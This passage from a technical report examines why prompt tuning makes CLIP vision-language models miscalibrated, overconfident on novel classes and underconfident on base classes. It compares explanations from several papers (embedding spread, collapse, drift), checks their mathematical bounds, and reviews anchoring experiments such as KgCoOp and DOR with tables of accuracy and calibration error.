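On DTD, the gap between the largest logit and the average of all the others grew after tuning, again on both base and novel classes. This held for every method tested except KgCoOp, whose penalty limits the increase.

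A wider gap suggests higher confidence but doesn't guarantee it, because confidence depends mostly on how close the second-largest logit is to the largest. DTD, for example, has 23 novel class names. Suppose the largest logit is 28 and the other 22 logits have a mean of 22, a gap of 6. If those 22 are all equal, the confidence is 0.95. If one of them is 27.5 and the rest are slightly below 22, the gap is still 6, but the confidence is 0.61.

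Greater spacing also does not necessarily worsen calibration. The table gives the novel-class ECE that Wang, Li and Wei report for the two datasets they used for these measurements.

| Method | UCF101 | DTD |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 5.52 | 8.89 |
| CoOp | 18.09 | 26.49 |
| CoCoOp | 4.39 | 16.40 |
| MaPLe | 3.65 | 15.54 |
| PromptSRC | 3.24 | 6.42 |
| CoPrompt | 2.60 | 8.64 |

On UCF101, CoCoOp, MaPLe, PromptSRC and CoPrompt all spread the names of novel classes further apart than zero-shot CLIP does, and so have higher divergence scores, but their calibration error is lower. A higher divergence score alone therefore does not show that a model is overconfident. Zero-shot CLIP is underconfident on the novel classes of DTD and may be on those of UCF101, so moving the names moderately further apart could correct that, though CoOp would then be moving them much too far.

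### How cross-entropy could cause the overconfidence

Wang, Li and Wei explain CoOp's overconfidence as a chain of effects that starts with the cross-entropy loss. For a training image of class $y$, the derivative of the loss with respect to each cosine is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{ce}}{\partial \cos(\mathbf{f}, \mathbf{w}_j)} = \begin{cases} 100\,p_j & \text{if } j \ne y \\ -100\,(1 - p_y) & \text{if } j = y \end{cases}$$

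Tuning moves the cosines against this derivative, so it raises the cosine of the correct name and lowers those of the wrong names, especially those with high probabilities. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, if the top class is correct, the derivatives are −15.6, 11.4 and 4.2. They shrink as the probability of the correct class rises but never reach zero, so widening the gaps between the correct and wrong names' cosines still lowers the loss even when every training image is already classified correctly.

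CoOp can't move the image vectors, so it has to widen the gaps by moving the text embeddings. The embedding of each base class name moves towards its own images and away from those of other base classes, which separates the base names from each other. This separation requires images from every class, because with a single image, two wrong names could both move away from it and stay close to each other.

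CoOp is tuned without images of the novel classes, but it uses the same context vectors for novel and base names. The argument depends on the assumption that vectors that separate "archery" from "biking" also separate names that appear only at test time. The loss doesn't guarantee this, and the main evidence for it is the higher divergence score for novel names on UCF101.

Wider spacing between the text embeddings increases the gap between the top logit and the rest, which raises confidence on both base and novel classes. Wang, Li and Wei support this step with a proof for two classes, which the next section covers. Accuracy also rises on base classes, so the higher confidence is justified there, but it does not rise on novel classes, and the model becomes overconfident on them.

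CoOp's accuracy on novel classes falls, as shown earlier, but the spacing between text embeddings does not directly explain the loss. The embeddings can move farther apart and still classify images correctly. Accuracy falls only if some of them move in the wrong direction relative to the images, which neither proximity nor feature divergence measures.

The same argument could explain why KgCoOp is underconfident on base classes. Its penalty limits how far the base names spread apart, so confidence rises less than accuracy. This explanation does not require the base names to move closer together.

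### Narrow margins and collapsing embeddings

The two 2026 papers describe the base classes differently. Sharifdeen and colleagues write that prompt tuning narrows the margin between the top class and the runner-up on base classes, which makes the model underconfident, and widens it on novel classes, which makes the model overconfident.

The evidence consists of reliability diagrams and scatter plots of the variability of these margins against ECE. Higher variability goes with a lower ECE on base classes and a higher ECE on novel classes. This correlation cannot show that tuning made the margins on base classes smaller, because more variable margins can be either larger or smaller on average. For example, margins of 1, 5 and 9 vary more than margins of 2, 2 and 2, and also more than margins of 20, 20 and 20.

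The paper also uses "margin" in two senses. The first is the gap between the logits of the top class and the runner-up. The second is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any wrong class. The two are equal when the prediction is correct. If the top logit is 28 and the correct class is the runner-up at 25, the first margin is 3 and the second is −3. On novel classes, where CoOp makes more mistakes than zero-shot CLIP, the two margins could change in opposite directions.

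Ahamed and colleagues describe the change using two angles: $\theta_{jk}$, between the tuned embeddings of two classes, and $\theta_j$, between a class's tuned and zero-shot embeddings. In their account, tuning reduces $\theta_{jk}$ for base classes, which they call embedding collapse, and this limits how confident the model can be. Tuning also increases $\theta_j$, which they call semantic drift and hold responsible for overconfidence on novel classes.

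The paper combines the two angles into an "angular margin", $\theta_{jk} - \theta_j$, where $\theta_{jk}$ is the angle between the embeddings of two class names and $\theta_j$ is the angle one of them has moved from its zero-shot position. If two names are 40 degrees apart and one has moved 15 degrees, the margin is 25 degrees. Across datasets, a larger margin goes with a lower ECE. For novel classes, the paper reports that embeddings closer to their zero-shot positions go with a lower ECE.

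For base classes, Ahamed and colleagues call the correlation across datasets weak. They argue that an experiment still supports the link, because a penalty that pushes class-name embeddings apart lowered MaPLe's base-class error. This is better evidence than the correlation, but it shows that extra spacing helps MaPLe, not that ordinary tuning had reduced the spacing. The same penalty would help a model whose embeddings had spread out during tuning, but not enough to match its higher accuracy.

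One would also expect a weak correlation because ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. CoOp is overconfident on the base classes of some datasets and underconfident on those of others. More spacing would increase ECE on the first group and reduce it on the second, so a plot of all the datasets together would mix the two effects.

### Could different methods or settings explain the conflict?

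Wang, Li and Wei report that tuning spreads the text embeddings of base classes apart, while Ahamed and colleagues report that it brings them together. For novel classes, inflated margins and drift are both consistent with wider spacing.

The choice of method does not explain the conflict. All three papers cover CoOp, KgCoOp and MaPLe, and Wang, Li and Wei found a higher divergence score for both CoOp and MaPLe. The 2026 papers present narrow margins and collapse as general effects of prompt tuning, so an explanation limited to one method would not be enough.

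For CoOp, Sharifdeen and colleagues report a learning rate 2.5 times the one Wang, Li and Wei used, and their smaller batch gives four times as many steps per epoch. The prompt could therefore move roughly ten times as far per epoch. If cross-entropy pushes base class names apart, these settings should usually spread them more, although a learning rate that is too high can also make tuning unstable.

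By the same calculation, the settings for MaPLe are almost equivalent. Wang, Li and Wei used a learning rate of 0.0026 with a batch size of 4, a ratio of 0.00065, and the settings Sharifdeen and colleagues state give 0.000625. Settings are therefore a poor explanation for MaPLe but remain a possible one for CoOp. The same holds for Ahamed and colleagues, who seem to have reused most of these runs.

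The two scores are similar. To keep class names apart, Ahamed and colleagues compute each name's highest cosine similarity with any other name and average it over all names. The feature divergence score equals one minus this average when $M = 1$ and the distance is one minus the cosine similarity. If both papers measured nearest neighbours this way, one could not find that the same embeddings had spread out while the other found that they had collapsed.

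An average over all pairs of names can behave differently. Suppose four aircraft names form two pairs of similar models.

| | Cosine within each pair | Cosine between pairs | Average over all six pairings | Distance to nearest name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| After tuning | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.20 |

The average similarity between class names has risen, which looks like collapse, but each name is twice as far from its nearest neighbor, which looks like spreading. Cross-entropy could plausibly cause this pattern because it pushes hardest against the wrong classes with the highest probability. Ahamed and colleagues plot average similarities in at least one comparison, so the collapse they report and the rise in feature divergence might both be real.

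The more important difference is that Wang, Li and Wei compare tuned embeddings with zero-shot embeddings on the same dataset, while the 2026 papers mainly relate margins or angles to ECE across datasets and tuning configurations. The names of aircraft variants are presumably closer together than the names of everyday objects even before tuning, so a high ECE on a dataset with tightly packed names does not show that tuning moved them closer together. Neither 2026 paper gives the average angle or margin before and after tuning in its main text. Ahamed and colleagues compare the similarity between names with and without one component of their method, but both models are tuned.

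### A check against average confidence

Published accuracies and calibration errors allow a rough test of the claim that tuning reduces confidence on base classes. Average confidence differs from accuracy by at most the ECE, as shown earlier. Ahamed and colleagues report that zero-shot CLIP has a base-class accuracy of 69.21% and an ECE of 3.79, averaged over ten datasets, so its average confidence is at most 73.0%. The table uses the same rule to bound average confidence for the five methods in their paper that tune only text prompts.

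| Method | Base accuracy | Base ECE | Average confidence, at least | Change from zero-shot CLIP, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 81.54 | 6.82 | 74.7 | +1.7 |
| CoCoOp | 80.57 | 4.52 | 76.1 | +3.1 |
| KgCoOp | 81.72 | 6.37 | 75.4 | +2.4 |
| ProDA | 78.24 | 4.02 | 74.2 | +1.2 |
| ProGrad | 76.61 | 5.15 | 71.5 | −1.5 |

Tuning raised CLIP's confidence on base classes for the four methods that also change the image side (MaPLe, PromptSRC, HiCroPL and MMRL), by at least 6.1 to 10.7 points depending on the method. For ProGrad, the fifth method, confidence may have risen or fallen slightly. The underconfidence that remains on base classes is relative to the higher accuracy after tuning.

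This makes it unlikely that tuning generally narrows the margins on base classes, but does not rule it out, because confidence barely changes once a margin is large. For example, if two images have margins of 10 and 0 against a single rival, the average margin is 5 and the average confidence is 0.75. If both margins are 3, the average margin is smaller but the average confidence is 0.95.

Confidence can also rise while the text embeddings move closer together. The difference between two logits is $100\,\mathbf{f}\cdot(\mathbf{w}_i - \mathbf{w}_j)$, so it depends only on the component of $\mathbf{w}_i - \mathbf{w}_j$ along the image vector $\mathbf{f}$, which the distance between the two text embeddings doesn't measure. Suppose two text embeddings are 0.6 apart, with a component of 0.02 along the image vector. Their logits differ by 2, and the confidence in a two-class task is 0.88. If tuning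 reduces the distance to 0.4 but increases the component to 0.05, the logits differ by 5 and the confidence is 0.99.

### Limits of the correlations

Correlations between embedding positions and calibration could have a common cause. A class with an unusual name may lie far from the base names because the name was rare in CLIP's training captions, and CLIP may classify its images badly for the same reason. The proximity plots would then show greater overconfidence for distant names even if distance had no effect. Rarity is a weaker explanation for the rise in confidence for these names, but an unusual name may also have few other novel names close to it, which could raise confidence.

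Correlations across datasets also rest on few datasets. With ten, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. The datasets also differ in number of classes, type of image and task difficulty, each of which could affect both the angles and the ECE. The link between logit gaps and confidence, by contrast, is largely arithmetic, because softmax turns gaps into confidence. Finding that inflated gaps accompany high confidence therefore restates the overconfidence without explaining why tuning inflated the gaps.

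For some methods, the text embeddings alone are not enough to explain how tuning changes the logit gaps. Wang, Li and Wei start from the observation that prompt tuning leaves image vectors unchanged, which holds for CoOp and KgCoOp. But MaPLe and PromptSRC also tune the image encoder, as Wang and colleagues point out, so their logit gaps can widen even if no text embedding moves. Sharifdeen and colleagues plot margin distributions from MaPLe, so those may also reflect changes in the image embeddings. CoCoOp produces new text embeddings for every image, so it has no single divergence score unless one averages over images.

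Visual prompt tuning changes only the image encoder, yet its calibration error on DTD's novel classes is higher than zero-shot CLIP's. Changes to the image encoder can thus worsen calibration even when the text embeddings of the class names don't spread, collapse or drift. Computing MaPLe's logits with tuned text embeddings and original image embeddings, then with original text embeddings and tuned image embeddings, would show how much of its error comes from each side.

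## Mathematical arguments about spread and confidence

Two papers support their explanations of the miscalibration mathematically. Wang, Li and Wei prove that, in a simplified two-class model, confidence rises on average when the logits vary more. Ahamed and colleagues derive limits on how much text embeddings can change the probabilities, and use them to argue that embedding collapse causes underconfidence on base classes. Both derivations are correct, but neither is enough to establish the paper's explanation. The proof covers confidence but not accuracy, and the limits restrict confidence only when the embeddings of the class names are within a few degrees of each other.

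### Why more variable logits raise confidence

According to Proposition C.1 in the appendix of Wang, Li and Wei, if the logits $z_1$ and $z_2$ of two classes are independent draws from the same normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected confidence increases with $\sigma$ for any $\mu$.

With two classes, the softmax turns the logits $z_1$ and $z_2$ into the probabilities $s(z_1 - z_2)$ and $s(z_2 - z_1)$, where $s(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function. Confidence is the larger of the two, $s(|z_1 - z_2|)$, so it depends only on how far apart the logits are. The mean of the logits has no effect because adding the same number to both leaves the softmax unchanged.

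The difference between two independent normal variables with variance $\sigma^2$ is itself normal, with mean 0 and variance $2\sigma^2$. It therefore equals $\sigma\sqrt{2}\,U$, where $U$ is a standard normal variable, and the expected confidence is

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\max}] = \int_0^\infty s(\sigma\sqrt{2}\,u)\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,e^{-u^2/2}\,du$$

The weights in this average do not depend on $\sigma$, and the sigmoid increases with $\sigma$ for every positive $u$, so the average increases with $\sigma$. Wang, Li and Wei reach the same result by differentiating the integral with respect to $\sigma$.

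Suppose the logits have a variance of 1, which at CLIP's logit scale of 100 means that the cosines have a standard deviation of 0.01. Evaluating the integral numerically gives an expected confidence of 0.73. If the standard deviation of the cosines doubles to 0.02, the variance of the logits rises to 4 and the expected confidence to 0.83. These two confidence values, like the other worked numbers in this section, were calculated for this report and not taken from the papers.

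### What the proposition assumes

The restriction to two classes matters least. In *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) show that multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 raises the top probability for any number of classes. The reason is visible when the confidence in the top class $k$ is written in terms of the gaps to its rivals:

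$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{-(z_k - z_j)}}$$

Multiplication widens every gap, so every term in the sum shrinks. This holds for each image separately and doesn't require the logits to be normally distributed or independent. Proposition C.1 is a special case, because raising $\sigma$ multiplies all the logits' deviations from their common mean by the same factor.

The result depends on all the gaps growing together. Murugesan and colleagues conclude that a larger logit range, meaning the distance from the largest logit to the smallest, raises confidence. A larger range doesn't necessarily do so, because confidence depends mostly on how far the largest logit is above the second largest, which the range doesn't measure. Their experiments show that the range grew along with miscalibration when they adapted CLIP and tested it on unfamiliar kinds of images. The length of the logit vector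 shrank in the same tests, which is evidence against an earlier theory that longer logit vectors cause overconfidence.

Independence is a stronger assumption. All of CLIP's logits for an image come from the same image vector, so they tend to rise and fall together. If two logits each have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. In the example, raising the variance from 1 to 4 would not change the expected confidence if the correlation also rose from 0 to 0.75.

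In the proposition, both logits also have the same mean. Suppose instead that one class's logit is higher by 3 on average, because most of the images belong to that class. If the standard deviation of the difference grows from 1 to 3 while the average difference stays at 3, the expected confidence falls from 0.93 to 0.89. With the extra variation, more images have nearly equal logits, and confidence cannot rise much for the others.

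A further step connects the logits to the text embeddings. Wang, Li and Wei write that because the image vectors stay fixed, the spread of the text embeddings translates into the variance of the logits. They do not prove this. For two names with text embeddings $\mathbf{w}_1$ and $\mathbf{w}_2$, the variance of the logit difference across images is

$$100^2\,(\mathbf{w}_1 - \mathbf{w}_2)^\top \Sigma\,(\mathbf{w}_1 - \mathbf{w}_2)$$

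where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the image vectors. If the two names move apart along the line that already joins them, doubling their distance quadruples the variance. If they also move in a direction in which the images barely differ, the variance can fall while the distance grows. Their measurements don't settle which happens, since the published spread scores come from UCF101 and the logit gaps from DTD.

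Even if all these assumptions hold, the proposition does not predict overconfidence, because it does not involve true labels and so cannot determine accuracy. In the example, confidence rises from 0.73 to 0.83. If the model's accuracy was 73% and stays there, the model becomes overconfident by ten points. If accuracy rises to 83%, it still matches average confidence, and if it rises to 90%, the model is underconfident by seven points. Explaining why CoOp is overconfident on novel classes therefore also requires the separate observation that accuracy on those classes does not rise as much as confidence.

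### Two limits from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

Ahamed and colleagues start from the angle $\theta_{jk}$ between the tuned embeddings of two classes. If $\tau$ is the logit scale, the denominators of the softmax cancel in a ratio of two probabilities, which leaves

$$\log\frac{p_j}{p_k} = \tau\,\mathbf{f}\cdot(\mathbf{w}_j - \mathbf{w}_k)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never larger in size than the product of their lengths. The image vector has length 1. The text embeddings also have length 1, so the squared length of their difference is $2 - 2\cos\theta_{jk}$, which equals $4\sin^2(\theta_{jk}/2)$. Hence

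$$\left|\log\frac{p_j}{p_k}\right| \le 2\tau\sin\frac{\theta_{jk}}{2}$$

The second limit concerns the drift $\theta_j$ of a class's embedding from its zero-shot position. The same two steps give

$$\left|\tau\,\mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{w}_j - \tau\,\mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{w}_j^{\text{clip}}\right| \le 2\tau\sin\frac{\theta_j}{2}$$

Both limits require vectors of length 1 and a classifier without a bias (a per-class constant added to the logit). CLIP meets both conditions, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* states. With a bias, two classes could have very different probabilities even if their embeddings were identical.

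Ahamed and colleagues conclude from the first limit that collapse caps the confidence in the top class, no matter how easy the image is. They use this limit to motivate a training penalty that pushes class names apart.

### How small the angle must be

Collapse can cap confidence in this way only if the limit is low enough to matter. The table shows the limit at a logit scale of 100. The last two columns give the highest possible confidence when there are one or 49 other classes, all at the stated angle from the top class.

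| Angle between names | Largest log-ratio | Largest ratio of probabilities | Highest confidence, 2 names | Highest confidence, 50 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 1.7 | 5.7 to 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 1.26° | 2.2 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 3.5° | 6.1 | 450 to 1 | 0.998 | 0.90 |
| 5° | 8.7 | 6,100 to 1 | 0.9998 | 0.99 |
| 10° | 17.4 | 37 million to 1 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |

With two names, the limit keeps the ratio below 9 to 1, and so confidence below 0.90, only if the names are less than about 1.3 degrees apart. The threshold is higher for longer lists because the rivals' probabilities add up: 3.5 degrees for 50 names and about 4.8 degrees for the 500 base classes of ImageNet. At 10 degrees, the limit has no practical effect.

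Published measurements suggest that the names are much farther apart. *A-TPT* (Ahamed, Miriya Thanthrige and colleagues, 2025), by the same first author, studies test-time prompt tuning, which adjusts the prompt to each unlabelled test image. It reports the angular distance between CLIP's class-name embeddings on Caltech101 with the ResNet-50 encoder. The distance ranged from 0.461 to 0.643 for five hand-written prompts and was between 0.622 and 0.659 for the tuned prompts.

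If these distances are in radians, they equal 26 to 38 degrees. They cannot be typical distances in degrees, because a hundred names only 0.46 degrees apart would limit confidence to about 2%. The prompt with the 0.46 distance had an accuracy of 80.1% and an ECE of 10.84, so its average confidence was at least 69%. If the values were cosine distances, the angles would be larger.

The prompt with the closest names had the highest ECE, 10.84, compared with 5.66 for the hand-written prompt with the most widely spaced names. But for names 26 degrees apart, the largest possible log-ratio is about 45, far more than any confident prediction requires. This limit therefore can't explain the difference in ECE, and it would still have no effect if tuning halved the angle.

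Caltech101 is a favourable case because its names refer to very different objects. Names such as "2012 Acura RL Sedan" and "2012 Acura TL Sedan", both base classes of StanfordCars, are presumably much closer, and the limit could matter for a few such pairs. But KgCoOp is as underconfident on EuroSAT, which has only five base classes, as it is on StanfordCars. Ahamed and colleagues (2026) report a base-class accuracy of 86.14% and an ECE of 11.90 for KgCoOp on EuroSAT, so its average confidence is at least 74.2%. The limit would cap confidence at that level only if the five names were within about 1.4 degrees of each other. Names for land types as different as forest and highway are very unlikely to be that close, especially as KgCoOp's penalty keeps them near their zero-shot positions.

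Collapse could still lower confidence without coming near the limit. The exact log-ratio is

$$\log\frac{p_j}{p_k} = 2\tau\sin\frac{\theta_{jk}}{2}\cos\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the image vector and the line joining the two text embeddings. If $\alpha$ stayed the same and the distance between the names halved, a log-ratio of 2 would become 1, and confidence between two classes would fall from 0.88 to 0.73.

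But a small change in $\alpha$ can outweigh a shorter distance. For names 26 degrees apart, a log-ratio of 2 corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 87.5 degrees. Moving $\alpha$ to 85 degrees doubles the log-ratio, which cancels the effect of halving the distance. Training with cross-entropy favors this kind of change on base classes, and in the earlier check, tuning raised average base-class confidence for most methods. The limit therefore gives almost no support to the claim that collapse causes base-class underconfidence. Supporting that claim requires measurements of logit gaps before and after tuning.

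### Drift has a size but no direction

The limit on drift restricts how much a logit can change, but not whether it rises or falls. Ahamed and colleagues nevertheless conclude that as drift grows, the margin on novel classes "inflates". For logits of 28, 26 and 25, confidence in the top class is 0.84. If that class's embedding drifts by 1.15 degrees, its logit can change by 2 in either direction. If the logit rises to 30, confidence becomes 0.98. If it falls to 26, the top two classes tie at 0.42 each. If drift raised all three logits by 2, confidence would not change.

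Like Wang, Li and Wei, they explain the upward direction by assuming that the shared context vectors affect novel names in the same way as base names. This does not follow from the geometry. Tuning could equally raise the logit of a wrong novel name, which would lower accuracy, or bring two novel names closer to a tie.

The limit does guarantee that small drift can't change confidence much. The log-ratio of two classes can change by at most the sum of their limits. If each name moves by at most 0.1 degrees, the log-ratio changes by at most 0.35, and a confidence of 0.75 between two classes stays between 0.68 and 0.81. At 5 degrees of drift, the log-ratio could change by 17. Anchoring therefore guarantees nearly unchanged confidence only if it holds the names almost exactly in place. Any benefit from looser anchoring must come from the direction in which the names move, or from how far the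 logits change within the limit.

The two limits also do not lead to the "angular margin" $\theta_{jk} - \theta_j$ that the 2026 paper relates to ECE. By the triangle inequality for angles on a sphere, this difference is a lower bound on the angle between the old position of name $j$ and the new position of name $k$. A large margin means that $k$ has not moved close to where $j$ used to be. It does not determine the gap between their logits for any image, and it does not include how far $k$ has drifted.

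Both limits also apply equally to base and novel classes. If collapse capped confidence, it would do so for any group of names that moved together, and drift can change the logits of base names as easily as those of novel names. Explaining underconfidence on base classes and overconfidence on novel ones therefore requires assuming that collapse dominates among base names and drift among novel names, but the inequalities give no reason for that difference.

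## Experiments that change the tuning or rescale the confidence

Measurements of tuned embeddings show that spread and overconfidence occur together, but not that one causes the other. Experiments that change the tuning test this more directly. A penalty that holds text embeddings near their zero-shot positions cuts CoOp's calibration error on novel classes by about half or more, even when it applies only to random nouns from a dictionary. Pushing class names further apart does not lower the error. Rescaling the logits after tuning lowers it, but a single scale that suits the novel classes leaves the base classes badly calibrated.

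### Raising the strength of the anchor

KgCoOp's penalty has a weight $\lambda$, normally 8. With a weight of 0, KgCoOp is the same as CoOp, so varying $\lambda$ isolates the effect of the penalty. Wang, Li and Wei varied it on UCF101 and found that a larger weight reduced the spread of both base and novel names, bringing it close to zero-shot CLIP's. In a second sweep, averaged over 11 datasets, a larger weight also improved calibration on novel classes but worsened both accuracy and calibration on base classes.

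They published both sweeps as charts without numbers, so the tables give exact values only for the two ends. The table below adds accuracy and a row for the method described in the next subsection.

| Model | Base accuracy | Base ECE | Novel accuracy | Novel ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.49 | 3.58 | 74.32 | 4.61 |
| CoOp, no anchoring | 82.97 | 3.07 | 61.74 | 14.58 |
| CoOp with base names anchored (KgCoOp) | 82.29 | 5.82 | 72.21 | 4.48 |
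| CoOp with dictionary nouns anchored | 83.20 | 2.67 | 72.01 | 6.49 |

Some tables in the same paper give CoOp's novel-class error as 14.49 instead of 14.58, which makes no difference here.

The penalty restores most of the accuracy that CoOp loses on novel classes. If CoOp is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence on novel classes is 76.3%. Raising accuracy to KgCoOp's 72.2% without changing confidence would shrink the gap between confidence and accuracy from 14.6 points to 4.1. KgCoOp's actual average confidence lies between 67.7% and 76.7%, so the penalty may have lowered confidence by several points or not at all. The sweep therefore fits the claim that less spread means less confidence on novel classes, but better accuracy alone could explain the result.

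The base classes are a cleaner test because their accuracy hardly changes. By the earlier calculation, average confidence on them is at least 79.9% for CoOp and, if KgCoOp is underconfident throughout, about 76.5% for KgCoOp. The penalty then lowers accuracy by 0.7 points and confidence by at least 3.4 points, so anchoring the base names does limit confidence on those classes.

Adding the same penalty to other methods also raised error on base classes and lowered it on novel classes, but by smaller amounts. MaPLe's base error rose from 2.75 to 4.01, and its novel error fell from 5.46 to 4.29. CoPrompt's base error rose from 2.60 to 4.01, and its novel error fell from 5.96 to 4.99. CoPrompt already has its own penalty, which may be why its novel error fell less than MaPLe's.

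### Anchoring words from outside the dataset

One way to test whether anchoring base names holds back confidence on base classes is to anchor something else. Wang, Li and Wei did this with Dynamic Outlier Regularization (DOR), which anchors nouns from WordNet, an English lexical database with more than 150,000 words.

The method first removes the base class names from the list of nouns. Zero-shot CLIP then embeds each remaining noun in a fixed prompt, and the method ranks the nouns by their average cosine similarity to the base names and keeps the top 5,000. For aircraft, the list includes "airliner" and "jetliner", and for pets, "spaniel" and "bulldog". Each training step draws a fresh batch of $B$ nouns $o_1, \dots, o_B$ and adds a penalty to the cross-entropy loss:

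$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ce} + \lambda\Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\cos\bigl(\mathbf{w}_{o_b}, \mathbf{w}_{o_b}^{\text{clip}}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_{o_b}$ is the noun's embedding with the tuned prompt, and $\mathbf{w}_{o_b}^{\text{clip}}$ is its embedding with the hand-written one. The penalty has essentially the same form as KgCoOp's, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 equals $2(1 - \cos)$. The important difference is which words it applies to.

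With this penalty, CoOp's novel-class error falls from 14.58 to 6.49, and its base-class error falls slightly instead of rising. Base accuracy is about the same as KgCoOp's, but average confidence on base classes is at least 80.5%, about four points higher than KgCoOp's. Underconfidence on base classes therefore comes from anchoring the base names themselves, not from anchoring in general.

Wang, Li and Wei replaced the base-class names in KgCoOp's penalty with outside words in steps of 10%. As the share of outside words grew, calibration on base classes improved, while the novel-class error stayed about the same.

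They also compared the gradients of the penalty and the cross-entropy loss with respect to the prompt vectors. The cosine between the two gradients was mostly negative with KgCoOp, CoPrompt and PromptSRC, and mostly between −0.1 and 0.1 with DOR. Two unrelated gradients with thousands of entries would also be nearly perpendicular, so the DOR result means that anchoring outside words interferes little with fitting the base classes, but not that it helps.

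DOR can increase the error on base classes. With CoCoOp, the base-class error rose from 3.60 to 4.22, while the novel-class error fell from 6.14 to 4.02. With DEPT, the base-class error rose from 6.04 to 7.67, while the novel-class error fell from 14.58 to 7.50.

As with KgCoOp, much of CoOp's improvement in calibration error on novel classes could come from accuracy, which rises by 10.3 points with DOR. But accuracy cannot be the main reason on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, where DOR lowered CoOp's novel-class calibration error from 61.28 to 14.99 and raised accuracy only from 31.58% to 35.68%. Average confidence there is at most 50.7% with DOR, and was about 93% with CoOp alone if CoOp was overconfident throughout. Anchoring dictionary nouns can therefore greatly lower confidence itself on a dataset where CoOp raised it far too high.

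#### Which words work

Varying which words are anchored tests how the damage from tuning spreads. If tuning moved a novel name mainly because it resembled particular base names, anchoring unrelated words should do little for it. Wang, Li and Wei compared four sets of words, all with CoOp and averaged over 11 datasets.

| Anchored words | Base ECE | Novel ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.07 | 14.58 |
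| Nouns most similar to the base names | 2.68 | 7.09 |
| Random nouns | 2.80 | 7.33 |
| Nouns least similar to the base names | 2.95 | 7.72 |
| The novel class names themselves | 3.13 | 4.34 |

The last row is an "oracle", a best case that a real user could not reproduce because the novel names are unknown during tuning. Its error of 4.34 is close to zero-shot CLIP's 4.61, which was almost guaranteed. CoOp leaves the image vectors unchanged, so a penalty that held the novel names exactly at their zero-shot positions would give exactly the zero-shot probabilities on novel images.

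Applying the penalty to random nouns achieves about 70% of the oracle's improvement, although most of these nouns have nothing to do with flowers, cars or textures. The learned context vectors precede every class name, and tuning apparently changes them in a way that disturbs the embeddings of almost any word. A penalty on an arbitrary sample of words limits this disturbance. The proximity plots suggest an explanation based on the distance between particular novel names and the base names, but that explanation would not predict such a large benefit from random words.

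The order of the three sets of nouns is less reliable than the gap between them and no anchoring. The most similar nouns beat the least similar by 0.63 points. But the main experiment, also with the most similar nouns, gives 6.49 instead of 7.09, a difference almost as large. Ranking the nouns by Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity lowered the novel-class error to 4.74, a bigger change than any difference between the three sets.

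A list of 5,000 nouns near the base classes of a pet or food dataset may well include some of the novel classes, so Wang, Li and Wei removed all novel class names from the pool and repeated the experiment. CoOp's error rose from 2.67 to 2.82 on base classes and from 6.49 to 6.77 on novel classes. MaPLe's error on novel classes rose from 4.44 to 4.51. Overlap with the test classes therefore explains very little of the method's benefit.

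The source of the words matters somewhat more. CoOp's novel-class error was 8.43 with entries from CLIP's own vocabulary and 8.37 with short sentences from the knowledge base ConceptNet. Both errors are higher than with WordNet nouns but far lower than with no anchoring. Keeping the same batch of words for 1,000 steps instead of drawing a new one every step raised the error from 6.49 to 7.43.

#### Where outside words fall short

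Anchoring base names still gives a lower novel-class error than anchoring dictionary nouns (4.48 vs. 6.49). Three datasets account for about three quarters of the difference.

| Dataset | CoOp | Dictionary nouns anchored | Base names anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGVCAircraft | 32.12 | 21.21 | 12.76 |
| DTD | 26.49 | 11.34 | 7.41 |
| StanfordCars | 11.81 | 8.01 | 3.35 |
| SUN397 | 15.98 | 2.31 | 1.51 |
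| ImageNet | 10.40 | 1.89 | 1.74 |

On SUN397 and ImageNet, whose classes mostly have ordinary names for places and things, the two kinds of anchoring work about equally well. The class names in FGVCAircraft and StanfordCars are model designations such as "737-300" and "2012 Acura TL Sedan". Dictionary nouns such as "airliner" and "sedan" are related in meaning but have a different format. The base names have the same format as the novel ones, so a penalty on them probably carries over better. DTD's classes are adjectives, while DOR anchors only nouns.

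This pattern suggests that the disturbance has a general part, which anchoring any words can limit, and a smaller part that depends on the kind of name. The smaller part is inferred from a few datasets, and testing for it would require anchoring invented aircraft codes or adjectives that are not in the test set.

The same idea works for methods that adapt the image side. Wang, Li and Wei tested it on four datasets by keeping the tuned representations of images from unrelated ImageNet classes near their original ones. The average novel-class error fell from 6.99 to 5.58 for visual prompt tuning and from 6.71 to 5.14 for CLIP-Adapter. The largest drop was on DTD, where the error for visual prompt tuning fell from 13.04 to 8.40.

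None of these experiments separates the effect of spread from the effects of the other changes that tuning makes. Anchoring a word keeps its embedding from drifting, but it also roughly preserves the word's distances to other anchored words and its alignment with images. A penalty that preserved the distances between names but let the whole group move would test the effect of spread more directly.

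### Pushing names apart or holding them in place

The two 2026 papers combine penalties of opposite kinds. One kind encourages separation between classes, which should raise confidence on base classes, and the other preserves the structure of zero-shot CLIP, which should protect the novel classes. Their ablations add the penalties step by step, which helps show what each one contributes.

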